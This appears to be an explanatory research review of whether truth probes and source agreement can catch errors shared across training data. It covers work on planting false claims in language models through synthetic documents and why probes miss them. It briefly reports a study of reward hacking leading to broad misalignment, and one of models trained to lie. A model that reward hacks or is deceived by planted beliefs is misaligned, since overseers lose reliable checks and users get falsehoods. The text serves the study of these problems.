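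### The model's own judgement

Even a probe trained on labelled examples may not track correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model endorses it when asked, two properties that normally coincide. For instance, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then confirm that this is right.

Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. He took one of each and recorded the activations at the end of the answer before asking the model whether the answer was correct. The important cases are wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

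Lu fitted a probe to correctness labels alone on one subject, either mathematics or the names of film actors, and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked the endorsed wrong answer above the rejected right one in 57% to 87% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. He then used both judgement and correctness labels to estimate a separate direction for each. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judgement direction ranked the endorsed answer higher and the share in which the correctness direction ranked the right answer higher.

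| Model | Judgement, mathematics to films | Correctness, mathematics to films | Judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In these pairs, the model always endorses the wrong answer, so a correctness score below 0.5 means that the supposed correctness direction tracked the model's judgement instead. Lu selected cases where the model was confident but wrong, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. An exception was Llama within mathematics, where the correctness direction worked on new questions and did slightly better than the judgement direction.

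A probe that follows the model's judgement may be a partial success for someone looking for latent knowledge. A model can produce a right answer by luck without encoding anything that marks it as right. But if the model has absorbed a shared error, its judgement will include that error, and so will the probe's output.

### Why received opinion is the hardest rival

A probe that tracks the words "Banana" and "Shed" is easy to rule out once someone thinks to check. So is one that tracks political leaning, because it will fail on questions about chemistry. But a probe that tracks what people believe passes nearly every check of this kind.

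Suppose experts are right about 995 of 1,000 questions. A probe for truth and a probe for expert opinion will give the same answers to those 995 and opposite answers to the five shared errors. If the experts also write the answer key, the opinion probe scores 100% and the truth probe 99.5%. Labels for easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, do not help distinguish the probes, because everyone agrees on the answers.

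Cluster normalisation does not help either. It can remove Alice's stated opinion because the sentence giving it is the same in both versions of a question. But agreement with received opinion reverses between the versions, so it cancels out of the average along with truth, and the clustering cannot detect it. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

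That distinction comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who imagined training a "reporter" to answer questions about what a model encodes. One reporter, the direct translator, answers from the model's own information. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them. In their camera example, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

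Some evidence suggests that models represent different points of view separately. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could read both what a character in a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which shifting activations along the directions such probes find changed how well models reasoned about beliefs. However, the text of these stories reveals what really happened, whereas no text in 1955 revealed the correct human chromosome number.

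### Could a few candidates be told apart?

Burns anticipated this problem in December 2022. He argued that a model would consistently encode only a few truth-like features, perhaps what is true, what a human would say and what a misaligned AI system would say. The model might work out whether a particular famous person would agree with a claim, but it would have little reason to unless prompted. Researchers could then list the candidates by finding one feature, searching for another uncorrelated with it, and repeating the search. He expected the final choice to take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, did not seem hopeless to him.

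For the last step, he proposed using questions that only a very capable model could answer. On these, the feature for human opinion should give about 50% to each answer, while the feature for the model's own knowledge should strongly favor one. Researchers could use this difference to identify the knowledge feature, then apply it to questions that people answer wrongly. The plan is reasonable and would need no answer key.

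Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because they expect models to encode the beliefs of many groups and people. The list could also be hard to make. Roger's 20 CCS probes pointed in different directions but had similar accuracy, so researchers would have to search for probes that give different answers, not just ones that point in different directions. Those answers would matter most on the few questions where truth and opinion differ.

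Some evidence favours Burns. Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed, such as the existence of the aether, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so a model can encode past opinion separately from truth. But people corrected these errors long ago, and the model learned from texts that include the corrections. Those texts contain no corrections of an error that everyone still shares. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also reports that after researchers plant false claims in a model through further training, probes tend to mark those claims as true.

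The proposed confidence test cannot use probabilities from a CCS probe, because the CCS loss pushes every output towards 0 or 1. Other current methods are also unreliable for this purpose, since they give confident outputs about political opinions and invented cities. People, too, are sometimes sure of answers they lack the evidence to give, as biologists were when they believed that humans had 48 chromosomes. A feature that represents human opinion would also give confident outputs on such questions, so the test would have to use questions that people recognise as open.

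The plan also needs the model to encode a truth-like feature that differs from human opinion. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 encoded only something close to what a human would say is true, and that a separate feature would appear only in much more capable models. Without that feature, even a complete list of candidates would not include the correct answer to a question that everyone gets wrong.

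## Does training on text favour truth over a consistent error?

Training rewards a model for predicting the next word correctly, whether or not the text is true. The model is therefore likely to encode truth separately from widely accepted opinion only if the difference helps it predict text. Truth can still gain an advantage when people's errors are random, because each particular mistake may then be less common than the truth.

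*Transcendence* (2024) illustrates this with two experts who are each wrong more often than right. Suppose each gives the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise gives a favourite wrong answer, a different one for each expert. A model that imitates both equally will give the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30%. The right answer is the most probable one, so a model that always picks its most probable answer will always be right. If both experts had the same favourite wrong answer, that answer would have a probability of 60%, and the model would always be wrong.

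In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on paragraphs about invented people and places. The paragraphs came from 100 simulated experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The gain therefore came from picking the most probable answer, which works like a majority vote.

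Abreu and colleagues note that this vote is unreliable in practice because non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. They proved that, with two experts, this requires that the expert who is better on a question is also, on average, more likely to write about it. This doesn't help when the experts share the error, because the better texts are then wrong too.

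### Training on contradictory solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training itself favours truth, beyond the effect of picking the top answer. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The models had no other training data, so they had no other information about which solutions were right.

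The main measure is the aggregate share. Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced for a problem, and calculated:

aggregate share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + sum of p(wrong) over all the listed wrong answers]

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that reproduced the corpus frequencies would have an aggregate share of 50%, whatever the errors looked like. A higher share means that training favoured the correct answer beyond its frequency.

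In models with 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the single false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable, but the share against the false rule was still only 49.3% among problems where both solutions had the same length. Training thus modestly favoured truth over random errors but did not favour it over a consistent error.

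Smaller models complicate the picture. The table also includes a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or wrongly.

| Aggregate share by model size | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem solved both ways, random errors | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Each problem solved once, random errors | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Each problem solved once, one false rule | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

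The smallest models' 18.6% may reflect weak mathematics rather than a preference for errors. A model that cannot yet do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, even if it has never read any. Krestnikov checked this by training models on correct solutions alone, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. A share above 50% is therefore good evidence of a preference for truth, but a share below 50% is ambiguous.

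The difference also appears when the models write out their own solutions. Models with 86 million parameters solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors, compared with 36% after training with the false rule.

Krestnikov tested larger models on problems that were not in their training data. Two sizes of a newer design, with 418 and 474 million parameters, had shares of 56.8% and 54.9% against random errors, and of 50.2% and 49.9% against the false rule. A 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 design averaged only 51.2% against random errors, which he calls inconclusive. The contrast between unpredictable and predictable errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. All these models are small by current standards and trained briefly on artificial mathematics.

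### Why the earlier results looked stronger

Earlier versions of the paper reported much larger effects because they used a different score. For each problem, Krestnikov compared the correct answer with one wrong answer. The pair score was the percentage of problems in which the correct answer was more probable. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of five wrong answers 10%. The correct answer is more probable than any wrong one, so the pair score is 100%, although the aggregate share is 50%. For the models with 86 million parameters, the pair score against random errors was 87.4%, while the aggregate share was 59.0%.

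The inflated score had produced a striking claim about competing falsehoods. Krestnikov had given each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two seemed to restore the preference for truth:

| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the correct answer | 46.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
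| Aggregate share of the correct answer | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

The second row shows that the total probability of the wrong answers had not fallen. It was split among them, so the correct answer could more easily score higher than any one of them. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with the idea that the preference for truth grows steadily as errors become harder to describe. The decline in the second row probably doesn't reflect a growing preference for falsehood either, since these were the smallest models, which spread probability over wrong answers anyway.

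The pair scores still help predict what a model will say. If two rival false theories each get a quarter of the probability and the truth gets half, the truth is the top answer even though training has not favoured it. If a single false theory got the other half, it would tie with the truth.

### What makes an error easy to learn

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. Predictable text takes fewer bits to store, so learning to predict a corpus is equivalent to learning to compress it. Suppose each problem has 16 equally likely wrong answers. Recording which one appeared takes log₂16 = 4 bits, or 20,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A false rule needs to be recorded only once, because every wrong answer follows from it, just as every right answer follows from the correct rule. A model with limited capacity might learn both rules equally well but fail to learn the random errors.

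The same reasoning predicts that if each problem's false solution follows one of two rules chosen at random, encoding it will take one extra bit, giving truth an advantage. The aggregate share showed no such advantage. In another series of corpora, Krestnikov made the false solutions progressively harder to describe, but the correct answer again did not gain. He now presents compression as an interpretation of the basic contrast rather than a measured result.

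He also tested whether predictability matters when there are many different errors. In this control, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers, and a digit of the problem determined which one. For example, the wrong answer might always be 7 too high when the digit was 3. A model could learn this rule, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%. When the rule depended on two or three digits, models learned it less well and the share rose back to about 50%.

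This suggests that varied errors lose their disadvantage if a model can predict which one will appear. Krestnikov is more cautious, because the corpora he compared did not contain the same problems. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was also almost twice as probable as the wrong answer the selector indicated. The low share may mean that the models were less confident in the correct answer, not that they had adopted the false pattern.

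In one case, training favoured the truth over a consistent error. The simplest corpus in the series with increasingly complex errors had a single false rule, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% in the two smallest sizes. Length does not explain this, because the solutions were almost equally long. This rule may have been harder to learn than the others, which would fit the truth's smaller advantage in larger models. Whatever the reason, training can partly filter out a consistent error.

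If a false rule is as easy to learn as the true one, a model favours whichever appears more often in its training data. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million parameters on varying proportions of correct solutions. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, this rose to 90%. Each problem has only one wrong answer, so these pair scores are not inflated.

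Random errors gain less than consistent ones from being common. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four random errors, a model that reproduced those frequencies would have given the correct answer a 20% share. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 36%, or 31% among solutions of equal length. Truth is at the greatest disadvantage against a consensus error, which is both consistent and far more common than the correct answer.

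### Ordinary text and contrary evidence

Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained models on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs. On new paragraphs, the models assigned the original a higher probability than the altered version in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not favour the true text.

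The matching test with random names is much less useful. The original won about 70% of pairs, but Krestnikov no longer interprets this figure, because a paragraph with several names has too many possible false versions to add up their probabilities. He could list the false versions for some paragraphs with a single name, which had 2,764 on average. But even models that had read only unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name less than 6% of the total probability. The Wikipedia results therefore support the finding about consistent errors, but do not show that training favours truth over random errors.

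Real corpora also contain evidence against false theories. An experiment in an earlier version of the paper added such evidence to problems that followed the false rule a × b = a × (b − 1). For 10 × 5, the rule predicts 40 items, but the text reported a count of 50. Adding these counts barely changed the models' preference. Krestnikov attributes this to the rule always falling short by exactly a, so the models could learn the mismatch as another regularity. When the text explained away each mismatch with a new excuse, the models still preferred the correct answer in only 48% of pairs in later problems without counts.

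Another set of problems linked the false rule to checks in other areas of mathematics. With these checks, the correct answer scored higher in 71% of pairs in models with 3.5 million parameters, up from 47% without them, and in 60.5% of pairs in models with 86 million, up from 51%. Krestnikov measured only pair scores here, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, training may favour a false rule less when the rule has to fit with many other things the model has learned.

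### How a model could learn a truth direction

Krestnikov's experiments concern the probabilities that models give to answers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues asked why a model's activations contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They propose that this direction helps with prediction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat.

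*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi and colleagues, 2024) offers a related account, in which a model learns to imitate different kinds of writer, some more truthful than others, and recognises them partly by their choice of words. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a truth direction could arise without such cues.

The paper's evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of event mentions had the label "certain-false", and pairs of mentions from the same article both had it about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" mentions may be accurate reports that something did not happen.

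To study the mechanism, they trained models on artificial sequences made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo" would be a true sequence. In a proportion ρ of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can better predict the last attribute. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is:

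H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit if half of the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has one layer. When it reads subject x followed by attribute y, it adds this signal to its activations:

signal = −α₁(x) + α₂(the subject that y belongs to) + β₁(the attribute that x usually has) − β₂(y)

The four weights, α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂, are positive, and each item in brackets has its own direction in the activations. For "France, Paris", the subject that Paris belongs to is France and the usual attribute of France is Paris, so everything cancels if the weights are equal. For "France, Rome", the signal contains France, Italy, Paris and Rome, which are all different, so nothing cancels. With all the weights at 1, the squared length of the signal is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

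Layer normalisation then rescales the model's activations to a fixed length. After a false pair, the leftover signal takes up part of that length and shrinks everything else, including the prediction of the next attribute, so the model becomes less confident. The rescaling also shrinks a component that would otherwise be identical in every sequence, so a linear probe can tell true from false by the size of that component.

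The model compares what it reads with what it has memorised, which is the attribute that most often follows each subject. This mechanism therefore does not detect truth as such, and Ravfogel and colleagues state that "truth" in their set-up means the frequent attribute.

The order of learning fits this description. In a one-layer model trained on 99% true sequences, memorisation took about 1,000 batches, while the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small models trained on English sentences, with true sentences placed next to true ones and false next to false, learned in the same order.

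Large models share some of this behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues placed two true or two false sentences before a factual statement, and Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending about 4.5 times as much probability after the true sentences as after the false ones. Moving the activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability after false sentences. This is good evidence that the model uses the reliability of the preceding text, but it does not show how the truth direction arose.

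The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model's recall of facts rose from under 1% after 1,000 training steps to 82% after 80,000. A probe's score for telling whether the preceding statements were true rose from chance level (0.5) to 0.80. Recall and the probe's score rose together more than in the artificial setting, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation created the direction. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

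### Why a consensus error should look true

If this mechanism carries over to large models, a model whose training text ends in 1955 should encode "human cells have 48 chromosomes" as true. This is an inference, because neither Krestnikov nor Ravfogel and colleagues tested a historical consensus. The model would have memorised 48 as the usual number, so a statement giving 46 would produce a mismatch, and in the one-layer model a mismatch marks a statement as false.

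The surrounding text would reinforce the error. A claim that the Earth is flat often appears among other falsehoods, so a model can learn to associate it with unreliable writers even if it is fairly common. But the figure of 48 chromosomes appeared in textbooks and journals, among mostly correct statements, so signs of a reliable text would make the model more likely to predict 48. If a biologist wrote 46, the mismatch would even lower the model's confidence in whatever the biologist wrote next.

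This inference is strongest for an isolated claim that nearly every source repeats. It is weaker where the false claim conflicts with much else in the corpus, as Krestnikov's linked problems suggest. It is also weaker where reliable sources disagree, since a model might then encode both answers and who accepts each. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their falsehoods were random substitutions, unlike real ones, and that their sequences lack the logical connections between real facts.

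One way to test the prediction is to use models trained only on old text. A quicker way is to train an existing model further on documents that all treat a false claim as true.

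## Can a probe detect a falsehood planted throughout the training documents?

Researchers can plant a false claim in an existing model with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on documents written by another language model. Every document repeats the claim, so they all share the error by design. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested whether probes could still tell true from false. This is probably the closest controlled test so far of whether a probe can detect a shared error.

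If the new training has changed what the model encodes, even a perfect probe will classify the planted claim as true. The probe could expose the error only if the model repeated the claim while its activations represented it as false.

### How researchers plant a claim

The procedure starts with a description, up to several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their state constitution in August 2022, when they actually voted to keep them. In that description, removal won 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and a ban took effect at once.

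A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and suggests specific documents of each type. It writes and revises these, producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained the model to predict the text, as in its original training. Without the web text, the model was more likely to bring up the planted subject in answers to unrelated questions.

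The unmodified Llama rated most of the documents as highly artificial, yet it adopted their claims after training on them. Adoption improved when the documents matched the description more closely and stated the claim more directly. More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but made it apply the claim more often in related reasoning. A coherence-based method would count the same properties, consistency and variety, as evidence for the claim.

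Even a warning at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened only the least plausible claims.

The claims fall into four classes by how strongly the model's earlier training text contradicts them. The cutoff is the date that text ends.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What contradicts it in the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
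| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |

Plausibility largely determined how well a claim took hold. Before planting any claims, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

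### A probe trained on ordinary facts

For the standard test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the planted claims. Each statement put a real thing in a category, for example classing a Colombian airline as a company or a plant. The probe used the activations at the last token in one of the model's middle layers. It also worked well on other collections of simple statements.

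They then used 40 two-answer questions about each planted claim. For gravity, the correct answer is the inverse square law and the planted answer is the inverse cube law. The probe classified each question twice as true or false, once with each answer attached. The implanted belief rate is the share of questions for which the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false.

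On this demanding measure, a probe that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that called both answers true would score zero. A low rate therefore does not prove that the probe recognised the falsehood.

For most claims, the probe usually marked the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, even though it had been trained on correct labels for ordinary facts. It did so less often for the most egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues did not test CCS, but a CCS probe that found the same truth direction without labels would make the same mistakes.

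However, the standard probe is weak evidence of what a model has absorbed. With no further training, a persuasive prompt asserting the false claim also led the probe to classify it as true, although prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. The probe may partly track whether the model is about to go along with a claim. Adding an instruction to distrust recent training lowered the implanted belief rate more for prompted models than for SDF models, which suggests that SDF had changed the models more deeply.

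### A probe trained to catch planted falsehoods

A planted falsehood might still differ from genuine knowledge in a way that the standard probe misses. To look for a difference, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had planted nothing about. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because half of the planted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by marking everything planted as false.

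This adversarial probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, including subtle ones that the standard probe had missed. But it still classified all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims as true. The published list of after-cutoff claims includes the shooting of two Minnesota legislators in June 2025, which happened, so either the list contains an error or the probe was right to classify that claim as true.

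The adversarial probe relied on labels showing which of the other planted claims were false, and nobody has such labels for an unknown error. In 1955, researchers would have labelled "human cells have 48 chromosomes" as true. A probe trained with that label would have learned to treat any internal sign of the error as a sign of truth.

The probe was trained without the label of the claim under test, so one could imagine training a probe on errors that people have already corrected and using it to look for undiscovered ones. This would work only if undiscovered errors left the same trace in the model as known ones. They may not in a current model, because its training documents include corrections of the known errors.

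Some of what the probe detected may have had little to do with truth. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features. Some were relevant to truth, such as features that respond to conspiracy theories or false geography, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal or unusual something is. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text did, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. Textbooks do not usually present a consensus as surprising, so a real shared error would lack this clue.

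Two other details support this. When the researchers left the planted true claims out of the probe's training, the probe could also use signs that a claim came from generated text, and it caught more of the before-cutoff falsehoods. To save computation, they had also left out the ordinary web text when planting the 40 claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text reduces the traces such training leaves in a model's activations. The adversarial probe may therefore have had an easier task than with the usual mixture.

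### Self-scrutiny, longer reasoning and debate

Asking a model to question its own answers requires no labels, so people could do it even for an error they did not know about. It also tests coherence, since the model could detect that a claim conflicts with other things it has learned.

Slocum and colleagues told their models that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This made the models only slightly less likely to answer as if the planted claims were true. When asked to find the errors in a text that contained a planted claim, the models usually missed the claim unless it was egregiously false. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

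In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The SDF models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world. Real-world facts that conflicted with the claim did not make them abandon it either, and they tended to reply that the matter was nuanced.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers planted six claims, none about events after the training cutoff, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They varied its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. The model switched between the planted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current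 training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so a model trained differently might do better.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. Belief in the planted claim dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account, but a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the unmodified model. The models deferred to whatever the search returned rather than recognising which account was true.

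These results probably overstate how firm the beliefs were, because the scoring discarded ambiguous answers. The claims tested also came with ready-made explanations.

### Does the original knowledge survive?

When a probe marks a planted claim as false, it may have detected an error that the model had absorbed, or the model may never have absorbed the error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked requires essentially the same methods as finding out what any other model believes. This uncertainty affects real experiments. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

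Some later experiments suggest that earlier associations can persist in a model that has adopted a planted belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model passes tests by exploiting flaws in them instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated situations. To try to prevent this spread, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed the new view, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate.

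They then trained the model to reward hack, and it became broadly misaligned, even more so than models that had never seen the documents. The documents had changed what the model said about reward hacking without breaking its existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. But when other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already have, later training did bring out those stances. The planted view was a value judgement rather than a fact, so the comparison with Slocum and colleagues is loose. Still, in both studies the planted material behaved most like genuine knowledge when it did not have to override something the model had already learned.

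Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, looked for the original knowledge inside the network. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts, varying the share of the text that was false. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was.

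The preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last layers. Copying activations from the original model into the altered one restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This repair requires a copy of the model from before it learned the error, which doesn't exist if the error was in the corpus from the start.

A method that needs no labels for the planted claims found much less. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, planted 25 claims from the same four classes in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. With it, they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model was producing text based on a false claim.

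In the original model, these words came up well above the usual level. An SDF model reacted the same way to other false claims, but showed little of this reaction to the claim it had been trained on. Someone using this tool to look for an unknown error of that kind would probably have missed it. The adversarial probe shows that such an error can still leave a trace, at least in a different model, but finding the trace took labelled examples.

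Other attempts to plant beliefs have had less consistent results. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to test smaller Llama models. It reports that planting a claim in a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs but also unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that planted documents on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted the model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in practical tasks. These subjects are matters of opinion as much as fact, which may be why the effect was shallower than the one Slocum and colleagues found.

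### How a real consensus error differs

For most of the planted claims, the model's earlier training data already contained the truth. The inverse square law had appeared in that data many times before the model was trained on 40,000 documents about an inverse cube law. This should make the planted error easier to detect than one that no text contradicts. The after-cutoff claims come closest to that harder case, and even the adversarial probe failed on them.

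That failure is not very surprising, though. Nothing in a model's pre-2025 training data could settle whether Indonesia would withdraw an application that January, and the unmodified model already treated many of the after-cutoff claims as plausible. With a scientific error, the corpus may contain indirect evidence against it, such as Painter's remark about his clearest cells. None of the four classes reproduces that situation. The subtle claims resemble scientific errors in subject, but the model's training data included text that contradicted them.

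In other respects, planted claims may be harder to detect than real errors. The generated documents include explanations that make the false claim fit with everything around it, whereas a scientific literature usually preserves some observations that conflict with the consensus. If a model connects those observations with the consensus, its activations might carry a trace of the conflict. SDF also has side effects that ordinary learning may lack. Sutradhar and Roger found that it weakened a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

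Krestnikov's models learned the false rule from scratch, which removes the advantage of earlier correct training, but he did not test truth probes. A more direct test would apply the leave-one-out method to a language model trained only on old text. Researchers could use current knowledge to label claims that were widely accepted at the time, train a probe on all but one of those that later proved false, and check whether it identified the omitted claim as false. They would also need many claims that were accepted then and still are, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the style of the period.

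If the probe worked, it would show that consensus errors share some feature inside the model, but nobody at the time could have labelled the examples needed to find it. Existing models of this kind may be too weak for a fair test. TypewriterLM, for example, recalled few events even from before its own cutoff, and a probe cannot find traces of evidence that the model never learned.

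## How much does agreement prove when sources can err together?

Probes are a way to look for truth inside a single model. A more familiar approach is to ask many sources and trust what they agree on. The classic argument for this is a theorem about majority votes on yes-no questions, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

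If each source is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of eleven 98.8%. Less accurate sources can also be reliable as a group if there are enough of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a group needs 17 voters for its majority to pass 80% accuracy if each voter is right 60% of the time, and 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time.

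A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists things that can affect many voters at once, such as shared witness reports, shared methods, heat or noise. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Two language models that have never interacted can share mistakes in the same way if their training texts overlap.

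### A hundred sources worth five

Correlated errors are errors that occur together more often than they would if the sources erred independently. The correlation r between two sources' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. To see what correlation costs, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and average the scores of n sources. If each source is right with probability s, then:

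variance of the average = s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent sources, the variance would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

When the average correlation r between pairs of sources is 0.2, 100 sources are worth about 4.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Four sources already reach half that limit. The formula behind these figures comes from survey statistics, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated answers from one language model. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar conclusion for sources that give numerical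 estimates.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

Estimating r properly requires an answer key for at least some of the items, because two excellent judges will usually give the same verdict simply by responding to the truth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for items that are really correct and items that are really incorrect. When the researchers pooled the items, two of their models appeared to have much more correlated judgements than the others, but the difference disappeared once they separated the two groups.

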